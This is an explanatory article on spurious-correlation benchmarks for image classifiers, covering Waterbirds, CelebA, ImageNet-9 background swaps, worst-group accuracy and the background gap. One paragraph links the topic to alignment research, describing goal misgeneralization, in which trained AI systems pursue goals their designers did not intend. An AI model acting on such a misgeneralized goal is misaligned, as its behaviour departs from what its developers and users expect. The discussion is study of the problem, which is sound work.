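# Background-swapped images and group-structured benchmarks for spurious correlations in image classifiers

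## What is a spurious-correlation benchmark?

A spurious-correlation benchmark is a set of labelled images used to test which feature an image classifier uses when two features predict the label about equally well in the training data. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled images and then score it on labelled images it wasn't trained on. A high score shows that the classifier has learned something that correlates with the label, but not what it has learned.

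Suppose every photograph in a collection is labeled waterbird or landbird, and every waterbird appears in front of water and every landbird in front of trees. A classifier could then label the whole collection correctly using either the bird's bill, feet and plumage or only the habitat. The habitat rule would label a picture of an empty lake "waterbird". If the developers set aside a random tenth of the collection as a test, both rules would still score 100%, because birds and habitats match there as they do in training. Adding more photographs with the same match would not show which rule the classifier had learned.

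For a toy version of the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, so it did well on new images of the same kind but no better than chance once the shapes appeared in other positions. People would have had shape in mind, but nothing in the training images favoured it over the other rules.

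The remedy is to break up the pairing by placing some waterbirds over land and some landbirds over water. These images keep the bird's label, and the two rules give opposite answers on them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) did this in a dataset named Waterbirds, pasting birds from one photo collection over landscapes from another. The table below gives the accuracy of two ideal classifiers on each combination of bird and background. The bird-only classifier uses only the bird and is always correct, while the habitat-only classifier uses only the background.

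| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Bird-only 100%, habitat-only 100% | Bird-only 100%, habitat-only 0% |
| Landbird | Bird-only 100%, habitat-only 0% | Bird-only 100%, habitat-only 100% |

The classifiers differ only in the two cells where bird and habitat disagree. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the general case. If each cue takes *L* values and accuracy is averaged over all cells of the table, a classifier that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% when that cue defines the labels and 1/*L* when another cue does, because the two cues coincide in only one cell out of *L*. With two kinds of bird and two habitats, the habitat-only classifier therefore averages 50%, the same as a coin toss. Only the accuracy in each cell distinguishes them, because the coin toss gets half of every cell right, while the habitat-only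 classifier gets two cells entirely right and two entirely wrong.

Real networks sometimes come close to the ideal pattern. Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network on images of simple symbols in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all agreed with the label, with three values for each cue. Two types scored near 100% when the test labels followed colour and 33.3% when they followed any other cue. The third, a ResNet-20, also relied most on colour but made some use of the other cues. On photographs of faces, none of the candidate cues (age, gender and ethnicity) explained the networks' perfect score on the matched cells. The researchers suspected a further cue that nobody had labelled, which a table like this one cannot test.

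### Cues, groups and scores

The *intended cue* is the feature that the label is supposed to depend on, here the bird. The *spurious cue* is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it, here the habitat. The people who set the task decide which cue is which. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) includes experiments on a variant of Waterbirds in which the network had to classify either the bird or the background. When it had to classify the background, the bird was the spurious cue. A spurious cue can still be useful. Waterbirds do live near water, and Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that people also use the background as context and may need it when the object is blurred.

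A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious cue, so two labels and two habitats make four groups. A *minority group* is one that is rare in training and in which the spurious cue points to the wrong label. Here the minority groups are waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. A minority group can still appear in the training set. In Waterbirds, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background in training and 5% does not, which leaves 56 waterbirds over land among 4,795 training images. Unlike the stars and moons, these training data therefore contain some evidence against the habitat rule. But the habitat-only classifier would still score 95% on test images in the same mixture, and few developers would worry about a score like that.

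*Standard training* minimises the average loss over all training examples; the papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier's output on one example misses the correct label. For *n* examples, each an image $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and with $\theta$ standing for the network's adjustable weights, standard training looks for

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

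Each example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds over land make up 1.2% of the average.

Average accuracy on a test set with the same mixture hides the minority groups in the same way. The usual replacement is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier does worst on. For a classifier *f* and a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid (x, y) \text{ in group } g\right].$$

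The bird-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 100%, and the habitat-only classifier has 0%. Trained networks usually fall in between. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. Because this result matches neither classifier, the table alone is not enough to interpret it.

For that network, Sagawa and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers, and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds. *Pretraining* fits a network to a large, general dataset, and *fine-tuning* continues the fitting on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. The network's behaviour therefore reflects both datasets, although Sagawa and colleagues controlled only the one used for fine-tuning.

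### Edited test images and planted correlations

Benchmarks in this field come in two families, and they answer different questions.

In one family of benchmarks, researchers edit test images and run an existing classifier on them. The main example is ImageNet-9, by Xiao and colleagues, which is built from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, then cut out the objects and placed them on other backgrounds. The link between object and background occurs naturally in ImageNet, because people photograph things where they usually find them. If an ImageNet classifier loses accuracy when only the background changes, that is evidence that it already relies on the background.

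In the other family, researchers know the correlation before training starts because they either added it to the training data or identified it there. Waterbirds and Colored MNIST have added correlations. Colored MNIST, for example, tints handwritten digits in colours that correlate with their labels. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, researchers select a label and an attribute that are already correlated, usually hair colour and gender. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Researchers then train a classifier on the skewed data and measure its accuracy on each group. This shows how training on a correlation of known strength affects the classifier.

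Conclusions from one family are easily misapplied to the other. Poor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds does not show that the same network would have misclassified a duck on a lawn before fine-tuning, because it may have learned to rely on habitat from the 4,795 images that Sagawa and colleagues deliberately skewed. ImageNet-9 can show that a trained classifier depends on backgrounds, but not how strong a correlation it takes to produce that dependence, since nobody set the strength. The distinction between the families depends more on how a dataset is used than on which dataset it is. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on edited versions of ImageNet-9, including one with random backgrounds, to study how controlled changes to the training data affect what a network learns.

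The bird images and the method are both still in use. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows a landbird over water that a network labelled a waterbird and, from a newer dataset, a small dog outdoors that a network labelled a big dog. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applies the method to text. The training set contained only restaurant reviews that were positive and mentioned the ambiance, or were negative and did not. A language model trained on these 4,038 reviews learned to predict that a review was positive whenever it mentioned "ambiance", and was tested on 4,279 counter-examples.

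That last paper belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. The same ambiguity arises there on a larger scale, because correct feedback during training can fit more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat spurious correlations in image classification as instances of this problem, including a wolf-or-husky classifier that responded to snow. Their definition does not require a network to contain an internal representation of a goal. For alignment researchers, an image of a bird against the wrong habitat is about the simplest available test of what a trained system has learned to track.

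### Early work on context

Researchers studied whether backgrounds help recognition before either family of benchmarks existed. Xiao and colleagues trace the question to 2003 work by Antonio Torralba, which showed that backgrounds carry information about objects, and to a 2007 study by Jianguo Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's group found that a recognition algorithm of the time depended on backgrounds and generalised better after training on varied ones.

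To test how much a deep network could learn without the object, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the rectangle around each object in ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet, an early deep image network, on what was left. It classified 14.4% of the test images correctly among 1,000 classes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With the classes merged into 127, the network classified 41.7% of the backgrounds correctly and human volunteers 18.4%. On the objects alone, the volunteers did better, scoring 81.3% against 75.3% for a network trained on objects.

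The comparison with people is uneven because the network had trained on 289,031 pictures without objects, and the paper reports no such training for the volunteers. An ordinary classifier also extracts less information from backgrounds than they contain. When Zhu and colleagues gave the blacked-out pictures to an AlexNet trained on whole photographs, it scored 3.8%, which is far above chance but far below what the backgrounds could support. This score is hard to interpret because the network had not been trained on images with large black rectangles. Xiao and colleagues later criticised the method for the biases that such patches introduce.

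In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, while for cows on a beach its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". To measure the effect, they used images from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from some of these locations misclassified 19.1% of other images from the same locations and 41.0% of images from locations not used in training. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these images as a test, pairing them with images from the African savanna to study shifts between regions.

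The background may not explain the whole rise in errors. When Beery and colleagues cropped each image to a box around the animal in the same paper, removing most of the scenery, errors fell to 8.1% at familiar places and 19.6% at new ones, so the rate still more than doubled from old places to new. The background left inside the box may have caused this, or lighting or camera angle may have. Camera-trap images cannot separate these explanations, because background, lighting and camera angle all change with the location. Cutting out one animal and pasting it over two different backgrounds changes the background while keeping the animal, its pose and the light on it the same.

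## How much do ImageNet classifiers rely on backgrounds?

ImageNet-9 applies this cut-and-paste test to ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues released it in 2020 with eight versions of the same test images. Some versions lack the object, one lacks the background, and three show the object in front of a background from another photograph. Comparing a classifier's accuracy on two versions gives an estimate of how much it depends on backgrounds, but some comparisons isolate the effect of the background much better than others.

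### Building ImageNet-9

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are narrow (116 of them are kinds of dog), and they did not have enough photographs with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is. Xiao and colleagues therefore merged 370 of the classes into nine with the help of WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The nine classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. For simplicity, they kept only photographs with exactly one box.

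Because a box around a bird also contains some leaves or water, the researchers used GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object's pixels from the pixels around it, to get the bird's outline. GrabCut sometimes keeps a large piece of the background or selects a region without the object in it. The researchers removed these failures from the test set by hand but left them in the training set. After balancing the classes, they had 450 test images and 5,045 training images per class, or 4,050 and 45,405 in all. They also assembled a training set about four times as large, IN-9L, from all the ImageNet photographs in these classes, with or without boxes.

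| Version | Object | Background | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing (the reference) |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle over the bounding box | Unchanged | The background, plus the size and position of the box |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with tiles of background | Unchanged | The background, with a less visible box |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | The background, plus the object's outline |
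| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | The object without context |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class | The effect of cutting and pasting, with a background that still fits the label |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class | The object, with a background that is uninformative about the label |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order | The object, with a background that always points to the same wrong class |

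For Only-BG-T, the researchers took the largest strip of the image outside the box and repeated it to cover the hole. They chose this crude method over a neural network that fills in missing regions because such a network may have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. The three mixed versions use these tiled images as backgrounds.

Newer datasets use better object outlines. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) placed objects from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with object masks, on real scenes, textures and plain backgrounds. They also collected human annotations of the resulting images' quality.

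### Backgrounds without objects

Backgrounds alone carry considerable information about the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of the three versions without objects and tested it on the original photographs. The three networks scored between 42% and 49%, compared with 11% for random guessing. On new images of the kind they had trained on, the Only-BG-B and Only-BG-T networks scored 54% and 50%. The No-FG network scored 71%, but its images showed the objects' outlines as well as the backgrounds.

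Even a rectangular hole where the object was can hint at its class, because objects of different classes tend to fill different shares of the picture. To measure this effect, the researchers tested a network trained on Only-FG, which shows objects on black and so offers no backgrounds to learn from. It scored about 23% on the background-only images, twice the rate of guessing. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15%. Some of the accuracy "from background alone" therefore comes from the object's size. However, these margins of 12 and 4 points over guessing can't simply be subtracted from the scores above, since a network trained on pictures with holes may learn to use the hole's size better than one that first sees holes in the test.

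An ordinary classifier may leave much of this information unused. A ResNet-50 trained on Original scored 41% on Only-BG-T, while five networks pretrained on all of ImageNet scored 12% to 21%.

More recent networks can still classify some images from the background alone, even on a harder task. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and tested classifiers on 1,000 classes instead of the nine in ImageNet-9. Six representative networks chose the right class for 13.3% of the pictures on average, against 0.1% for guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, roughly nine times the rate for shuffled answers. However, Bersch and colleagues filled the holes with an inpainting network, a technique the ImageNet-9 team had avoided. A person supervised the filling, which should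 have caught any obvious object, such as an insect, but perhaps not subtler traces.

### The background gap

A classifier can recognise a background without letting it override the object. To find out whether it does, Xiao and colleagues compared its accuracy on objects with fitting backgrounds and on the same objects with random ones. The *background gap* of a classifier *f* is

$$\text{background gap}(f) = \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on Mixed-Rand}.$$

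An ideal classifier that used only the object would have no gap between its accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. An ideal classifier that used only the background would score 100% on Mixed-Same and, if the random background classes are equally common, 11% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 89 points.

The background gap is measured from Mixed-Same rather than Original because Original has no pasted objects. Both mixed versions have rough edges where GrabCut went slightly wrong, and sometimes a rim of the old background around the object. These flaws alone may cause a classifier to make mistakes. The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell about 20 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, but about 14 of those were lost even when the new background came from the right class. The remaining 6 points are its background gap.

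The choice of baseline can change which network looks best. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) presents a new way to train vision-language models, which learn from images with captions, and compares it with two established training objectives, InfoNCE and SigLIP. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's features for Original images, then tested it on the mixed versions. They reported drops in accuracy from Original, and their own method had the smallest. SigLIP has the smallest background gap, by a slight margin.

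| Training objective | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Loss from Original to Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 18.09 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 17.21 | 11.26 |

A difference of 0.2 points is too small to rank two methods. But *LeVLJEPA* reports a loss 0.9 points smaller than SigLIP's on random backgrounds, and that advantage comes entirely from the step between Original and Mixed-Same, where the class of the background does not change.

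Mixed-Same is not a perfect control either. A bird from one pond, pasted over another pond, may have the wrong lighting or size for the scene, so the drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Same reflects both this mismatch and the pasting itself. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, isolated the effect of pasting by putting each object back onto its own photograph. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such images changed by more than eight. Of 20 classifiers, 18 passed on a first set of photographs and 14 on a second. Pasting alone therefore has little net effect on many classifiers when the outlines are good. Li used the outlines supplied with COCO, another photo collection, so the result does not show how much GrabCut's edges lower accuracy on ImageNet-9.

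In the 2020 experiments, the gap was 13 to 22 points for five networks trained on the nine classes with IN-9L, and 6 to 14 points for the five pretrained on ImageNet. Both ranges are well above zero, but much closer to the gap for an object-only classifier than to the gap for a background-only one. If about one Mixed-Rand image in nine gets a background from the right class by chance, the gap is slightly smaller than the effect of a wrong background. The 14.3-point gap for the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L would then be about 16 points if every background came from a wrong class.

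The smaller gaps of the pretrained networks look like good news, but the accuracies behind them are less encouraging. Xiao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 of each kind:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN-9L (nine classes) | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |

The pretrained network is barely more accurate than the other on random backgrounds. Its gap is smaller almost entirely because it is less accurate on *fitting* backgrounds. Neither the number of classes nor the amount of training data fully explained the smaller gaps, and the researchers left the cause open. A background gap means little without the two accuracies used to compute it, since a classifier that guessed at random would have a gap of zero.

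The gap had not disappeared by 2026. The three vision-language models in the comparison above, trained from a pool of about 92 million captioned images, have gaps of 11 to 12 points, a little below the 2020 range for networks that learned the nine classes directly. Bersch and colleagues tested a graded range of backgrounds rather than only fitting and random ones. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from classes increasingly different from the object's own, and measured how different two classes are by comparing the weights that ten ImageNet classifiers use to recognise them. Accuracy fell as the difference grew for all 35 networks in the study, including the vision-language model CLIP, by 9 to 19 points from the most similar backgrounds to the most different.

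This steady decline depends on the distance measure. The curves had other shapes when distances came from WordNet or from CLIP's text descriptions. The decline also came mostly from natural scenes. On some backgrounds, more often human-made ones, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene.

### Backgrounds chosen to cause errors

A random background may happen to be harmless, so Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst ones. They pasted objects over many backgrounds from other classes, and for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict that background's class.

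An object counts toward the 87.5% if even one of the many backgrounds tried makes the model misclassify it, so the percentage can only grow as the search includes more backgrounds. The figure shows that most objects can be misclassified on at least one background, but it isn't an error rate, because it doesn't measure how often backgrounds cause mistakes. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L still classified three out of four Mixed-Rand images correctly.

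Some backgrounds mislead the network far more often than others. The strongest insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, and 67% of those objects got that answer on at least one insect background. Most of the other insect backgrounds rarely changed the answer, and the other eight classes gave similar results.

This search doesn't show whether a background that causes one network to fail would do the same to another. Li tested that with eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, which can be paired one-to-one in 40,320 ways. Li found the pairing on which 20 ImageNet classifiers did worst on average, then tried it on other classifiers and new photographs. For the 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check, mean accuracy was 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. The pairing is therefore also hard for other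 classifiers, but the drop in accuracy is far smaller than a separate search for each image would suggest.

Airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea caused the largest losses. When Li removed airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea from the test, the largest remaining loss for any pairing was only about three points, and it was too uncertain to meet Li's own criterion. A background can also be hard without being unusual. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, while the sea appears in only 2% of its truck photographs.

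### Which images need their background?

The gap is an average, so it does not show for which photographs the background determined the prediction. Xiao and colleagues therefore sorted the test images one by one, using the same network's predictions on the original photograph, the Mixed-Rand version (a proxy for the object alone) and the Only-BG-T version (a proxy for the background alone).

| Category | Original | Object (Mixed-Rand) | Background (Only-BG-T) |
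|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Background and object required | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Background fools | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Background and object fool | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Background irrelevant | Right or wrong | Same as on Original | Either |

In the "background and object required" row, the network classified the image correctly only when it had both the background and the object. For a network trained on Original, the two "required" categories together made up about 35% of the test images, and "background fools" made up about 3%. In the paper's examples, such as an animal in surroundings that would suit another class, the network classified the image correctly once a random background replaced the real one.

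The 35% is probably too high. This network's accuracy was 32 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Original, but it was already 12 points lower on Mixed-Same. The sorting does not use Mixed-Same, so an image misclassified because of a ragged edge still counts as one that required its background. A random background can also mislead a network that would have recognised the object without a background. The same network scored 63% with objects on black and 54% on Mixed-Rand.

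The estimate also comes from a fairly weak classifier, trained on only 45,405 images and scoring 86% on Original. The pretrained ResNet-50 dropped 20 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, so by the same method at least 20% of the images would fall into the two "required" categories. But it had already lost about 14 of those points on Mixed-Same. It is therefore fair to say that a third of images need their background for one network under one method of counting, but not for ImageNet classifiers in general.

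A cleaner way to count background reliance is to compare the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of each image, as Lei You (2026) did for 72 networks. *DECAF* counts an image as showing background reliance if the network classifies the Mixed-Same version correctly and the random background then either changes its answer or lowers the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. It separately labels the cases in which the network switches to the class of the new background. If the network changes its answer for a fish on a background from a dog image, both "dog" and "reptile" count as background reliance, but only "dog" gets the separate label.

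### Training on random backgrounds

If networks learn to use backgrounds because backgrounds predict the label, then training them on images with random backgrounds should stop them. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand. The table compares this network with networks trained on three other sets.

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-FG | Only-BG-T | Background gap |
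|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 63.2% | 40.5% | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 61.7% | 41.6% | 23.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 74.9% | 14.6% | −0.2 |
| IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 84.1% | 43.6% | 14.3 |

Training on Mixed-Rand removed the gap. The network trained this way scored 18 points higher on Mixed-Rand than the one trained on Original, and 22 points higher on Mixed-Next, where the background always indicates the wrong class. Its accuracy varied by less than four points across the five test versions that contain the object, and it did little better than guessing on backgrounds alone.

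Training on Mixed-Rand lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs (Original) by 13 points. Most of that drop seems to come from learning on pasted images, including GrabCut failures left in the training set, rather than from the loss of background information. The network trained on Mixed-Same lost 11 points on Original, even though the backgrounds in its training images matched their labels. The two networks differ by only about two points, which could be chance.

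Training on a larger set of ordinary photographs helped with mismatched backgrounds about as much as training on random backgrounds did. The network trained on IN-9L was four points more accurate on Mixed-Rand than the network trained on Mixed-Rand, and the two were level on Mixed-Next. The IN-9L network was still 14 points more accurate when the background matched the object. A developer who wants the most correct answers would choose it for every version of the images that contains an object. The Mixed-Rand network is the better choice only if the answer must not change with the background.

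Removing the dependence may not require retraining the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) started with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and refitted only its last layer, which combines the features from the earlier layers into a score for each class. With the last layer fitted to Original images, the network scored 92% on Only-FG and 86% on Mixed-Rand. Fitting that layer to Mixed-Rand images instead improved both results significantly. Since the earlier layers did not change, they must already have been computing features that distinguish the objects, and at least part of the reliance on backgrounds came from how the last layer weighted the features.

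### When the background is evidence

Xiao and colleagues suggest that their networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, since most ImageNet photographs show an object that a person can recognise. They did not test people, but Zhu and colleagues found that volunteers were worse at identifying objects from backgrounds alone than a network trained on backgrounds.

On ordinary photographs, using the background helps more often than it hurts. In the image-by-image sorting, the background seemed necessary for 35% of the images and misleading for about 3%. Even if pasting explains a third of the 35%, the helpful cases outnumber the harmful ones by roughly eight to one. Training a network to minimise its average loss on such photographs therefore encourages it to use backgrounds, and it will usually be right if future images resemble the training photographs.

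The evidence is less clear on how much a suitable background helps classifiers recognize a clearly visible object. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs, but cut edges, which the originals lack, may account for some of that gap. Li used pasted objects in every comparison and found that no kind of background raised mean accuracy more than 1.3 points above plain grey. Even for airplanes, accuracy was four points lower against clouds than against grey.

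Classifiers have the best reason to use the background when the object is blurred or distorted, because the background is then legitimate evidence of what the object is. Xiao and colleagues therefore say that relying on backgrounds may be undesirable in some applications, but they don't treat it as an error in itself.

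## How are Waterbirds and CelebA built, and what do standard classifiers do on them?

For Waterbirds and CelebA, unlike ImageNet, researchers know exactly how many images of each group a classifier was trained on. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images but took the CelebA images, unedited, from an existing collection, so a failure is easier to interpret on Waterbirds than on CelebA.

### Building Waterbirds

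The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs labeled by species, each with a mask showing which pixels belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards, grebes and mergansers) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.

Each Waterbirds image is a bird cut out along its mask and pasted onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes. The land backgrounds are all bamboo or broadleaf forests, with no lawns or meadows. Every bird gets a new background, including waterbirds placed on water and landbirds placed on land, so a cut edge does not reveal an image's group.

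Only the training set has the 95:5 split between matching and mismatched backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, give the same counts for all three parts of the dataset:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
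| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The validation set is used to choose settings, such as how long to train, and the test set is used for the final score. In both, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because a 95:5 split would leave too few mismatched birds to measure accuracy on them reliably. The version of Waterbirds in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) has a validation set as skewed as its training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land, so a single bird changes that group's accuracy by almost 8 points. If a classifier's true accuracy on the group were 60%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 14 points with 13 images, 4 points with 133 and 2 points with 642.

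The even split also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where developers normally hold out part of the skewed training data for validation. Sagawa and colleagues expected a skewed validation set to make tuning for worst-group accuracy harder and noisier, so they balanced theirs to compare training methods under stable conditions.

Because the test set has a different mixture from the training set, they did not report the plain share of test images that a network classified correctly. They measured accuracy in each group and weighted the groups by their size in training:

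$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{n_g}{n} \, \text{accuracy}_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group *g* and *n* is the total. The weighting makes a large difference. A rule that used only the background would classify exactly half of the 5,794 test images correctly, but its weighted average would be 95%.

### Blond hair in CelebA

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces from the internet. According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), paid adult participants marked each of 40 attributes as present or absent in these photographs. Sagawa and colleagues used "Blond_Hair" as the label to predict and "Male" as the spurious cue, and kept the official training, validation and test sets.

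| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Dark-haired men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Sagawa and colleagues use "dark-haired" for everyone without the blond label, including people who are grey or bald. Blond men make up about 0.9% of each of the three sets. The researchers could not balance the test set as they had for Waterbirds, because they could not make more photographs of blond men. The standard error for that group is nearly 4 points, although the whole test set is more than three times as large as the Waterbirds one.

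The correlation also involves both classes in Waterbirds but only one in CelebA. In Waterbirds, both kinds of bird usually appear in their own habitat. In CelebA, 94% of blond people are women, but dark-haired people are 52% women and 48% men. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) also notes that only the blond class is correlated with gender. *SAGE* (2026) accordingly lists two minority groups for Waterbirds and only one, blond men, for CelebA.

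### How far would the spurious cue alone go?

On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that looked only at the background would have an accuracy of

$$\frac{3{,}498 + 1{,}057}{4{,}795} = 95.0\%.$$

Calling every bird a landbird would score only 76.8%.

The corresponding rule in CelebA is to label every woman blond and every man dark-haired. This is correct for 89,754 of the 162,770 training photographs (55.1%), while labeling everyone dark-haired is correct for 85.1%. Only 24% of the women are blond, so "dark-haired" is the better guess for women as well as men when gender is the only information used.

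But gender does change the odds that someone is blond, because only 2% of the men are. When the hair colour in a photograph is uncertain, a classifier will make fewer mistakes if it favours "blond" for a woman and "dark" for a man. In CelebA, the spurious cue usefully adds to the evidence from the hair, whereas in Waterbirds it could nearly replace the intended cue.

### Results of standard training

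Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each dataset until further training brought little improvement, which took 300 passes through the Waterbirds images and 50 through CelebA. The table compares the networks with the simple rules above.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses only the spurious cue, on the training set | 95.0% | 55.1% |
| Rule that always gives the commoner label, on the training set | 76.8% | 85.1% |
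| ResNet-50, average training accuracy | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-50, worst-group training accuracy | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, average test accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, worst-group test accuracy | 60.0% | 41.1% |

The network's average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds is only 2.3 points higher than that of a rule that uses no information about the bird, so an average this high is weak evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise birds.

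Both networks had fitted their minority groups almost perfectly during training. The background-only rule would have misclassified 240 of the Waterbirds training images, but the network misclassified almost none, so it must have used something besides the habitat for those images, either features of the birds or details of particular pictures. The low scores appeared only on new images. Shorter training or stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its data, can change those scores a great deal.

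Sagawa and colleagues' main results give only average and worst-group accuracy. The best source for accuracy in all four groups is *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). Its classifiers also used standard training, but with settings chosen for high worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so they are not the converged networks above.

| Dataset | Group | Share of training images | Test accuracy |
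|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired women | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired men | 41.1% | 99.3% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 47.2% |

On Waterbirds, accuracy was 26 points lower for landbirds on the wrong background and 24 points lower for waterbirds. Mismatched birds accounted for about 95% of the errors on the test images. The network used the background but did not rely on it alone. A background-only classifier would give the same answers for landbirds and waterbirds on the same kind of background, so its accuracies on the two would add up to 100%. The network's accuracies add up to 172% on land and 170% on water.

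Liu and colleagues' classifier has an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds when its four group accuracies are weighted by the training counts, and 86% on the same test images without the weighting. Sagawa and colleagues' converged network has the same 97.3% average, but its worst-group accuracy is 60.0%, compared with 72.6% for Liu and colleagues' classifier.

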